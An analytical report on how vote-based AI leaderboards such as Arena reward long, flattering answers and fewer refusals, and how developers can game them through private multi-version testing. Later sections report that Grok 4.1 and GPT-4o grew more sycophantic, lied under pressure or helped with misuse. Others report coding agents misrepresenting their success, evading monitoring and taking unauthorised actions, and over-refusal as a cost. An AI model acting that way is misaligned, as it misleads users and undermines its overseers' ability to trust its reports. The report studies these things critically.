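Here X records which two models were compared, and β holds the models' strengths. Z holds the differences in style between the two answers, and γ measures how much each difference affects votes. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, with zero giving 50%. Adding Zγ to the ordinary regression attributes to γ the wins that style can explain, so β is closer to what each model would score if both answers had the same style.

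The four style features are the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, LMSYS calculated:

style difference = (A's amount − B's amount) ÷ (A's amount + B's amount)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then put the four features on a common scale to compare their effects.

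Length had a far larger effect than lists, headings or bold text. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019 respectively. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose answers were one unit longer than its rival's would win 56% of battles against an equally strong model. That is worth about 43 ranking points, roughly ten times the estimated loss from refusing 2% of prompts.

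The correction changed the ranks of several well-known models. The table shows their ranks before and after it, on all prompts and on those LMSYS classed as hard. Statistically tied models share a rank.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
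| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

Before the correction for length and formatting, small models that gave long, heavily formatted answers ranked alongside much larger ones. But the corrected ranking may also be inaccurate. An answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, and the correction then removes credit that the model deserved. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials.

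In 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When Arena corrected for emoji and tone as well, Grok-3 fell in the rankings and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

Arena now publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. In August 2025 it made the version without style control the default for search, where style seemed to affect voters differently. This implies that the version with style control is the default for the other three.

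Style control reduces the reward only for the features it includes, so a developer that gains nothing from longer answers can still gain from a more confident tone. LMSYS mentioned that the regression could also include words associated with refusal, which would offset some of the penalty for refusing, but it did not include them in its four features.

### Training on the leaderboard's data

Developers can easily copy the formatting that Arena's users prefer. Users' other preferences are harder to see, but a developer can train on examples of what they ask and which answers they choose. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much such training helps. Many of them work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

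The researchers trained three copies of one of Cohere's small models for the same number of steps. Arena battles made up none of the first copy's training examples, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each copy then answered the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a test Arena's team built from difficult user prompts, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

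| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues read this as a sign that the model had overfitted, learning to suit one test without getting better in general.

Arena objected that the experiment did not involve its leaderboard, since ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, noting that ArenaHard's results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's rankings. But that correlation comes from models trained in many different ways, and it might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena's data. AI judges also treat some answers differently than people do, as Pasch found with refusals.

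The flat MMLU score is also weak evidence of overfitting, because training on open-ended requests wouldn't be expected to improve performance on a multiple-choice exam. A model trained on real users' requests may serve those users better. The experiment does show that training on Arena's data helps a model on Arena-like tests in a way that Cohere's other data did not. It did not measure whether the model also became less likely to refuse requests.

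Recent data are especially useful because some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word among those it received in January 2025. Since July 2025, Arena has limited how often the most repeated prompts can count, which removes about a tenth of all votes and should reduce the advantage of having recent data.

Developers receive unequal amounts of data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the prompts on the site. A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it, while one whose model runs on another company's servers had to ask Arena for a sample. Popular models also appeared more often. On the busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Arena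 replied that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give users a better experience.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate versions of a model that come from slightly different training runs and are about equally good overall. If it enters all of them on a leaderboard under anonymous labels and publishes only the highest scorer, that score will be too high on average, even if nobody cheats in any battle.

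Suppose every version has a true strength of 1,400 points, and each has collected about 1,000 votes, so that chance typically moves its measured score by 10 points up or down. A developer that enters one version should expect a score of 1,400. The expected highest score rises with the number of versions:

| Versions tested | Expected highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 1,406 |
| 10 | 1,415 |
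| 27 | 1,420 |
| 50 | 1,422 |

All the versions in this example are equally good, so the whole gain is luck. Fifteen points would have covered the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's overall leaderboard in September 2026, although scores there are less noisy because the models have more votes.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B under different labels. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. But a developer that can discard the lower score still benefits from that noise.

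Two versions of a larger Aya model, each slightly better than the other on some tests, scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. Their margins of error also overlap, so some of the 38-point gap may be luck.

The two sides disagree most about how much testing many versions raises the best score. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the gain was 50 to 100 points. Arena replied that this result depended on how much the simulated versions varied, which it said the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The calculation behind the table gives about 13 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is reasonable for versions whose scores differ only by luck.

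Arena also argued that this bias disappears as new users vote on the released model, and that any larger gain must come from real improvement. The first point is right, though the press may already have reported the inflated score by then. The second depends on what counts as improvement. Suppose ten versions differ in how much voters like them, typically by 10 points from their average, and chance typically shifts each score by another 10. The highest scorer in the initial vote will then be about 22 points above the average. About half of that lead is luck and will fade as new votes come in, but the rest will remain, whether voters prefer that version because it is more accurate or because it uses more emoji.

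Arena's published margins of error don't show this kind of selection. Next to each rank, Arena prints a "rank spread", the best and worst places the model could hold given the margins of error of all the scores. The spread reflects how many votes a model has, but not how many other versions of it the developer tried and dropped.

### Meta's 27 versions and Llama 4

Singh and colleagues collected samples of Arena's battles from January to March 2025 and traced the anonymous models in them to their developers. They found 27 from Meta, all in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Another 16 Meta models were on the separate leaderboard for questions about images. They found none from universities.

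The timing of some announcements also suggests parallel testing. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a newer Google model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that a developer could reach first place twice in about a week without testing several versions at once. But they could not see the private scores, so they could not show that Meta or Google chose a version because of its votes.

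On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, but the version on Arena's leaderboard was a different one, labelled "experimental". Three days later Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the public version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

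Findeis and colleagues later gave the public version the same prompts and compared its answers with the ranked version's published answers. The ranked version's answers were almost always longer and more enthusiastic, with scores of 0.97 and 0.95 on their scale, and used far more bold and italic text. They were also somewhat worse at following the format users asked for (−0.14). When Arena adjusted its ranking for emoji and tone as well as length and formatting, the ranked version fell.

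The two versions differed much less in caution. The ranked version was only slightly less evasive (−0.07) and slightly less ready to admit uncertainty (−0.03). Llama 4 is therefore good evidence that a developer tuned a model's style for voters, but not that it made the model less safe to win votes. But most Arena prompts are harmless, so comparing the versions on them could miss a difference in how they handle dangerous requests.

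### When selection makes a model less cautious

Choosing among versions of a model by votes lowers safety when the versions differ in how cautious they are, the features voters like come with less caution, and no safety test rules out a winner that isn't cautious enough.

Voters' behaviour meets the second condition at least some of the time. *EvalTree* (2025) examined Arena battles in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged one answer as toxic but not the other. Voters preferred the toxic answer 51% of the time and the other one 28% of the time, and called the rest ties. The non-toxic answer was often a refusal, so this partly repeats Pasch's finding. The tool also flags some harmless material, so the figures don't show that voters usually prefer dangerous answers. But a version of a model that produces more flagged answers will tend to score higher.

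One round of selection may have little effect on how often a model refuses. Suppose ten versions refuse 2% of prompts on average, and individual rates typically differ from that average by one percentage point. Suppose also that each additional percentage point lowers a version's score by about two ranking points, as estimated from Pasch's data, and that other differences in appeal and chance each move scores by a typical 10 points. The highest scorer will then refuse about 1.8% of prompts on average, because these other factors mostly determine the scores. If the developer builds ten new versions from each winner, the average falls to about 0.9% after five rounds, provided the versions keep varying as much.

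Selection has a larger effect if caution and style change together. Training that makes a model more eager and confident may also make it more willing to go along with a bad request. In an invented example where appealing style and refusal rate have a moderate negative correlation (−0.5), one round of selection lowers the expected refusal rate from 2% to about 1.3%. Because the developer looks only at the scores, it can cause this drop without intending or noticing it. Nobody has published how often Meta's 27 versions refused.

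A developer can prevent the worst of this by testing every version for safety and discarding those that fail before looking at the votes. Large developers usually run some safety tests before a release, but Arena's rules don't require these tests, and its rankings don't show whether a model passed. A test protects only against the harms it covers. Among the versions that pass, voters will still favour those that refuse less, even when the dropped refusals were justified.

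### Arena's reply and its current rules

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an undisclosed privilege of a few large companies. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. It said large companies submitted more because they build more models. It also said it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Both sides had a commercial interest in the outcome.

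Whether or not it was a secret, private testing was common. LMArena, as the company was then called, counted more than 300 pre-release tests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to a few versions at a time, such as three. As of October 2026, Arena's rules include neither measure. Developers may test several versions before release, subject to capacity. Arena sends them the results privately, and they can withdraw a version before its test is complete. They lose this option once a model is public, because Arena then completes the test and publishes the score.

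Arena did adopt other changes, including a public list of the models it has retired. In September 2025 it began to label a score "preliminary" if the model had been on the site anonymously before release, and it removes the label after enough new votes. In its reply to the paper, Arena had promised a similar label, lasting for 2,000 new votes, for developers that tested more than ten versions in parallel. The current rule covers every anonymously tested model that becomes public, but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

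Arena's rules on identical release address what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score before its model's general release must make the model available in Arena's own chat, promise publicly to release it within two weeks of the score, and confirm in writing that the ranked and released models are the same. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Developers must also keep a listed model available for at least 30 days.

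One possible gap in the rules was the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allowed a developer to choose the system prompt for its public model on the site. These instructions can change the length and tone of answers without retraining. The current rules no longer mention this option.

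Requiring developers to release the same model that they enter on a leaderboard makes the ranking less misleading, but it can increase the effect of tuning for votes on users. In 2025, Meta entered a customised version of Llama 4, while people who downloaded the model received a plainer one. Under the present rules, a developer that wants the votes must give everyone the version that won them, even if the tuning made it less cautious.

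### Manipulated votes

Everything described so far relies on users who vote honestly, but someone could also manipulate the votes themselves. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated several kinds of manipulation on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They raised the rank of nearly every model they tested, in some cases by dozens of places. The weakness comes from combining open participation with Bradley–Terry scores, so it affects even well-run leaderboards of this type.

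The simulations don't show that any developer has done this. They used votes from 2024, and in September 2025 Arena began discarding votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. The study proposes further defences.

Manipulated votes leave a model unchanged, so they don't make it less cautious. But they make its rank a less reliable guide for customers and investors, and a developer that loses places to a rival this way may feel more pressure to win them back by changing its own model.

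## What developers have changed, and how far rankings explain it

Some widely used chatbots have become more flattering, or more willing to help with misuse, from one version to the next. It is harder to show that a public ranking was the reason, because most changes that please Arena's voters also please a developer's own customers. One useful test in each case is to ask what the developer would probably have done without a ranking.

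### Grok 4.1

The strongest case comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025. The launch announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), gave the model's Arena rank as the first evidence of its general ability. With reasoning switched on, Grok 4.1 scored 1,483 points, 31 more than the best model from any other developer. Without reasoning, it scored 1,465 and came second. Its predecessor, Grok 4, had ranked 33rd. Google's Gemini 3 took first place with 1,501 points a few hours later, according to VentureBeat.

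xAI's own safety tests gave worse results for Grok 4.1 than for Grok 4. One of them measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A user asks, for example, which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and adds that it is probably nitrogen. A sycophantic model agrees, although the answer is hydrogen. Another test, MASK, gives the model a reason to lie, asks it separately what it believes, and counts how often the two answers conflict.

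The table combines results from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers a later model. Where xAI tested two versions of a model, the table gives both results as a range.

| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user's wrong suggestion | 7% | 19–23% | 3–4% |
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 46–49% | 27% |
| Helps with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
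| Helps with misuse while working as an agent | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Helps with misuse when its standing instructions encourage it | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Endorses a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |

Grok 4.1 did worse than Grok 4 on every row. The rise in sycophancy is far too large to be due to chance. The rise in dishonesty is less certain. MASK has 1,000 questions, so chance alone could produce a difference of three points, though six would be unusual. xAI changed the MASK test before it measured Grok 4.20, so that model's 27% may not be fully comparable. However, xAI reported that Grok 4.1 made fewer factual errors when users asked for information, so its honesty did not get worse in every respect.

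In the Grok 4.1 model card, xAI states that training the model to be less sycophantic reduced its sycophancy, but the table next to this statement shows a rate about three times Grok 4's. Both can be true if xAI was comparing Grok 4.1 with the same model before that training, a stage for which it published no figure. In that case, something else in Grok 4.1's development must have raised sycophancy by more than the training reduced it.

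The most likely cause is xAI's work on the model's personality. xAI used reinforcement learning to improve style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. In this method, a model practises on many prompts and learns to produce the answers that score best. Other AI models did the scoring. In an example from the announcement, a user writes about missing a cat, and Grok 4.1 gives a longer, more emotional reply than the older Grok and ends it with a heart.

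Arena's voters may well have liked Grok 4.1, but so did xAI's customers. In the first two weeks of November, xAI quietly gave early builds to a growing share of its users and ran blind comparisons. Users preferred Grok 4.1 to the model it replaced 64.78% of the time, equivalent to a gap of about 106 points on Arena's scale. A company with that result would almost certainly have released the model even if Arena did not exist. xAI also entered both versions of Grok 4.1 on Arena under code names before the launch, so it could have used the votes to choose between builds, but it has published nothing showing that it did.

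Grok 4.20 came out five months later with much less sycophancy. By then xAI was using an AI judge to spot bad behaviour during training and lower the model's reward for it. At least some of the extra sycophancy in Grok 4.1 was therefore not needed to make the chatbot likeable.

Grok's refusals have not declined steadily. Grok 4.1 answered 5–7% of the harmful requests in xAI's own test, and Grok 4.20 answered almost none. But on AgentHarm, which tests whether models will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, the rate rose from 4–14% to 30%. Outsiders can't tell whether Grok 4.1 refused less than Grok 4, because xAI found it had mistakenly tested earlier models only on the English prompts.

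### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

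OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as accuracy, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback is added with a weight of 0.3, the honest answer's total is 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.95, and the flattering one's is 0.87. If a second change adds another 0.3 to the weight of users' approval, the totals become 1.10 and 1.14, and the model learns to flatter, although either change alone would have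 left it honest.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its safety tests mostly covered users with bad intentions, and none of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the users' response was good. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, later said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

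OpenAI blamed a signal based on feedback from its own users. Neither this account nor OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, mentions Arena or any other leaderboard. Companies don't always disclose their motives, but user feedback is enough to explain the episode, and it would very probably have happened without public rankings.

It is still relevant to leaderboards, because a thumbs-up and an Arena vote measure nearly the same thing. In both cases a person reacts to an answer within moments of reading it and has no way to record whether the advice later turned out well. In its shorter account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A developer that weighted Arena votes heavily in training would run the same risk.

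### Altman's memo

Evidence about what developers tell their staff is scarce. The most direct evidence is a memo that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent in December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 was drawing attention away from ChatGPT. Altman declared a "code red" and put off projects such as advertising and a personal assistant so that staff could improve the chatbot. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, quotes the memo, which the Wall Street Journal had obtained: "we should be at the top of things like LM [A]rena."

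In the memo, the head of a leading developer treated a place on Arena as a company goal. Altman also asked for "better use of user signals", seven months after OpenAI had blamed such signals for GPT-4o's flattery. Tangermann concludes that OpenAI was willing to make its models more sycophantic, but that is an inference. The quoted passages contain no request to reduce refusals or skip a safety test. A team can also climb a leaderboard by making a model more accurate.

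Altman was mainly worried about losing users to Google, so he would probably have sent a memo about improving ChatGPT even if Arena had not existed. The ranking gave staff a numerical target. If they pursued it, they had not reached it by the first week of September 2026, when, according to IT之家, Arena's overall top ten contained seven models from Anthropic, two from Meta, one from Google and none from OpenAI.

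### Anthropic's lead

Anthropic's success is the best evidence that a developer can rank first without giving up safeguards. Its models held the top five places on Arena's text leaderboard in July 2026 (Elmarhar, 2026, *The World's Best AI Models Have a New King*). At the end of that month, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,509 points and Anthropic had seven of the top ten models, according to IT之家. Fable 5 was still first in September, even though Anthropic's screening sent some prompts to a weaker model.

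This safeguard probably loses Fable 5 few votes. If it catches 1% of the prompts in Arena's battles and the substitute is 50 points weaker than Fable 5, the substitute would win about 43% of the affected battles against an opponent equal to Fable 5, instead of 50%. That would lower Fable 5's overall win rate by 0.07 percentage points, or about half a ranking point. Refusing the same prompts outright would lower its score by about two points, by the estimate based on Pasch's data. Fable 5's lead is therefore good evidence that a developer can protect against some dangers with little loss in ranking, but much weaker evidence about safeguards that leave the user with no answer.

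Fable 5 also had a large enough lead to lose some votes and still rank above every other developer's models. In September it was eight points ahead of the closest one, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and refusing another 2% of prompts would have lowered its score by about four points.

Anthropic does not appear to have put this ranking first. Its Claude Opus 5 joined the text leaderboard in July 2026 and scored 1,493 in September, 12 points below Opus 4.6, which had joined in February. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But on Arena's separate ranking for web development, Opus 5 had scored 103 points more than Opus 4.8 at the start of August. This pattern fits a company that cares more about programmers than about casual voters, though Anthropic may have wanted to improve both scores and managed only one.

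The result for Opus 5 concerns priorities in general, not safety in particular. Its rank disproves the strong claim that a developer must abandon its safeguards to reach the top of a vote-based leaderboard. But Anthropic might still have trained its models to refuse less than it would have without a leaderboard, while keeping more safeguards than its rivals.

### Other reasons for fewer refusals

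A fall in a model's refusal rate is weak evidence that its developer was trying to win leaderboard votes, because developers have other reasons to want fewer refusals. For example, users complain about over-refusal, and would do so even if leaderboards didn't exist. xAI's stated policy is to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". The company trains Grok on harmful and harmless requests so that the model learns to tell them apart.

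Business customers add to this pressure. A company that builds a product on another developer's model pays for the text the model reads and writes, even when that text is a needless refusal. It can test several models on its own customers' questions and switch to the one that answers the most. The developer it leaves loses revenue directly, whereas a drop in Arena's rankings reduces revenue only if customers notice. For a developer that earns most of its money from businesses, these tests could easily matter more than public votes.

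New training methods can also reduce refusals without making answers more dangerous. In August 2025 OpenAI described a method called safe completions. It rewards the model for answers that are as helpful as they can be while staying safe, rather than teaching it to judge whether a request is acceptable and then either comply or refuse. Someone who asks how an explosive works might get the general chemistry and the history, but no quantities or assembly steps. xAI says it used similar techniques for some subjects in Grok 4.20.

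These partial answers make refusal rates hard to interpret. Suppose an older model refuses 40 out of 100 borderline questions and gives dangerous details in six of the 60 it answers. A newer model refuses ten, partially answers 50 and fully answers 40, giving dangerous details in three. A researcher who counted only refusals would see a drop of three-quarters and conclude that the developer had made the model less safe, even though the number of dangerous answers had halved.

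The newer model would probably also win more votes, since users tend to prefer a partial answer to none. Leaderboards may therefore have encouraged developers to adopt safe completions sooner. If so, the pressure to climb the ranking has sometimes improved safety, and someone who only compared ranks with refusal rates would mistake the improvement for harm.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

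Researchers who studied surgical report cards could compare states that published death rates with states that didn't. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for AI. Neither Pasch nor Singh and colleagues compared developers that face a ranking with similar ones that don't.

Such a comparison is difficult because Arena ranks models from all the leading developers at once, and people everywhere can read the results. Companies without models on Arena are mostly small or don't sell a general chatbot, so they differ from ranked companies in many other ways. There is also almost no earlier period to compare with, because Arena opened only months after ChatGPT was released.

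Another obstacle is the small number of cases. A surgeon treats hundreds of patients a year, but a developer might release five models, each differing from the last in training data, size, safety training and personality. Outsiders don't see the versions the developer rejected, and they can't rely on developers' safety reports to fill the gap, because companies change their tests between models, as xAI did.

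### A study that could be done

Studying changes to the leaderboards themselves can avoid some of these problems. On 5 November 2025 Arena added separate rankings for eight occupational fields, including medicine and law. Before then, a model's refusal to discuss drug doses affected only its general scores. Afterward, it could also lower the model's rank on a medical leaderboard that hospitals and health companies might read. If rankings make developers less cautious, refusals should have fallen faster in those eight fields than on subjects that got no ranking, such as personal relationships.

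A researcher could write several hundred prompts for each subject, some harmless, some borderline and some dangerous, and put them to models from before and after the change. These fixed prompts would do the job that heart attack patients did for Dranove and colleagues, by keeping the cases the same whatever the developers decided. The estimate would be:

effect = (change in refusals on ranked subjects) − (change in refusals on unranked subjects)

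If refusals fell from 6% to 3% on medical and legal prompts and from 5% to 4% on the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of two percentage points (−3 − (−1)). Subtracting the change on the other prompts removes the effect of anything that influenced all subjects equally, such as a general effort to reduce over-refusal. A lower refusal rate could come from safe completions, so to learn whether safety suffered, the researcher would also have to grade the answers for dangerous content and count partial answers separately.

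Part of this study is possible now. DeepSeek and some other developers publish models that anyone can download and keep, so their older versions still exist in the form that Arena tested. DeepSeek's V3.1 joined the text leaderboard in August 2025, before the change, and its V4 joined in April 2026, after it. Models that run only on a company's own servers are harder to study because the company can alter or withdraw them. Researchers would have to save those models' answers as each model appears.

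But the new rankings were a modest change, because votes on medical questions already counted towards the general leaderboard. A small effect would also be hard to detect with few developers. If the difference between ranked and unranked subjects typically varies by three percentage points from one developer to another, a study of ten developers could not reliably distinguish an effect of less than about two points from chance. More prompts would not help much, because the uncertainty comes from differences between developers.

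A sharper test would need a bigger change in how much refusals hurt a model's ranking. Arena could introduce the correction for refusals that LMSYS once suggested, but only on its text leaderboard. That would immediately remove most of the benefit of refusing less from the text ranking. Developers that had been cutting refusals to win votes would then have less reason to continue, while those responding to complaints or customers would carry on as before. Arena would have to give little warning, because a developer that knew months ahead could adjust its training early and make the comparison less clear.

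Developers could answer part of the question sooner from their own records. A company that tested ten versions of a model on Arena knows how often each one refused, how it scored on safety tests, how many votes it won and whether it was released. If the released versions were regularly the most popular on Arena but not the safest, and the company's own user trials had favoured other versions, the public ranking would most likely explain the choice.

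## What happens when safety itself is ranked

For years, few public rankings deducted points for harm. An early exception, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), compared 24 models on tests covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. At the time, leading models had results on only 12 of 102 published safety benchmarks. At least four more safety rankings appeared between July and December 2026. A developer can rise in these rankings by making its model more cautious, whereas rankings based on votes reward less caution. How much caution a ranking encourages depends largely on whether it also penalises a model for refusing harmless requests.

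### Harmful requests paired with harmless ones

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines four public evaluations with a fifth that Artificial Analysis wrote to check whether a model still refuses when a user tries to get around its safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) acknowledges that a model that refused everything would come first in a ranking based on refusals alone. The index therefore gives each model both harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. It measures the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, then averages the two, giving more weight to refusals.

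The first version of the index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as hacking attacks, the sexual abuse of children, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends heavily on context. It also leaves sycophancy for a later version, so it would not have shown the rise in sycophancy between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1.

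NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both build models, helped Artificial Analysis draw up the wider list of risks behind the index. This gives some developers influence over what the index measures, although the harms are so widely condemned that there is little room to favour anyone.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, with any filters the developer has added. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers without such filters, because a person with bad intentions could leave them out. This fairly tests what such a person could do. It is less useful to a bank that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter, because the bank's system may be safer than the model's score suggests.

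### Why the weights decide the order

Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 75% and answers 99%. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, A scores (2 × 95 + 80) ÷ 3, or 90, and B scores 83. If answering harmless requests counts twice as much, A scores 85 and B scores 91. The table adds two other scoring rules and a third model that refuses everything.

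| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals count double | 90 | 83 | 67 |
| Equal weights | 87.5 | 87 | 50 |
| Harmless answers count double | 85 | 91 | 33 |
| Harmonic mean | 86.9 | 85.3 | 0 |

A and B tie when refusals carry about 49% of the weight, and equal weights happen to put A half a point ahead. Equal weights may sound neutral, but choosing them affects the ranking here. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an index that uses equal weights to combine its different measures.

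The last column shows a weakness of ordinary averages. With refusals counting double, the useless model that refuses everything would narrowly beat one that refuses half of harmful requests and answers 99% of harmless ones, which scores 66. HiveTrace, which ranks filters that screen text for harmful content, avoids this with a harmonic mean:

score = 2 × refusal rate × answer rate ÷ (refusal rate + answer rate)

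If either rate is zero, so is the score.

Weights also determine how many needless refusals a developer can make without lowering its score. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones that resemble them. Refusing one percentage point more of the harmful requests prevents ten harmful answers. If refusing harmful requests has twice the weight of answering harmless ones, the developer can also refuse up to two percentage points more of the harmless requests, or 200 of them, without lowering its score. That allows up to 20 needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented, which is reasonable if the answer would have given real help with a biological weapon but excessive if the same information is in any library.

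Even a small change in scoring can reorder a real safety ranking. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, many of which put the model under pressure to lie, manipulate a user or resist correction. An AI judge marked each response from 1 to 5, and a mark of 4 or 5 counted as a pass. Grok 4.1 came eighth by pass rate, with 66.7%, but would have come eleventh by average mark, behind Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B, which all had slightly lower pass rates.

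### Ranking agents by what they do

An agent can do harm without any harmful request, for example by deleting files that the user wanted to keep. On 8 October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index based on real sessions in which users gave agents work to do. It counts three kinds of misbehaviour:

- unauthorised actions, which the user did not ask for;
- false attribution, in which the agent credits a statement or fact to the wrong source;
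- deceptive completion, in which it claims to have finished a job that it hasn't.

The first edition covered 27 models and more than 90,000 sessions. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report on Arena's latest funding.

Anthropic did much better on Arena's ranking of programming agents. Its models held the first three places in the *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, and Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points. The score doesn't count any of the three misbehaviours. The two lists are six weeks apart and cover different versions of some models, so they don't prove that models that are better at programming misbehave more. But a developer whose agents often overstep can still reach first place on the coding list.

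Small differences on the Alignment Index probably mean little, because serious misbehaviour is rare. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them, and seriously evaded monitoring in about another 2%. If Arena's sessions were spread evenly across models, each would have about 3,300, and a 2% rate would mean about 67 bad sessions. Chance could move that rate by half a percentage point in either direction, so the index couldn't reliably distinguish a model with a true rate of 2% from one with 2.5%.

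An agent can also avoid all three misbehaviours by attempting less. One that asks for permission before every step will take few unauthorised actions, and one that openly gives up on hard tasks does not falsely claim to have finished them. Users may well prefer an honest failure to a false success, but someone choosing an agent would need to read the index alongside Arena's task completion figures.

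Arena's second safety ranking, published on 3 December, measures whether agents carry out harmful requests. IT之家 reports that Arena drew on 180,000 real conversations to pick 735 requests that a model should have refused. They involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models in an environment cut off from the internet. Other AI models judged whether the agent had helped.

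On average, the agents helped in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, helped least often (3.6%), followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro (8.4%). MiniMax's M3.1 Flash helped most often (44.2%). The agents helped more often with fraud (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%). Those that began by using a tool went on to help 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. In 29.5% of cases, an agent refused only after it had already taken some action, so a test that checked only the final reply would have missed that action.

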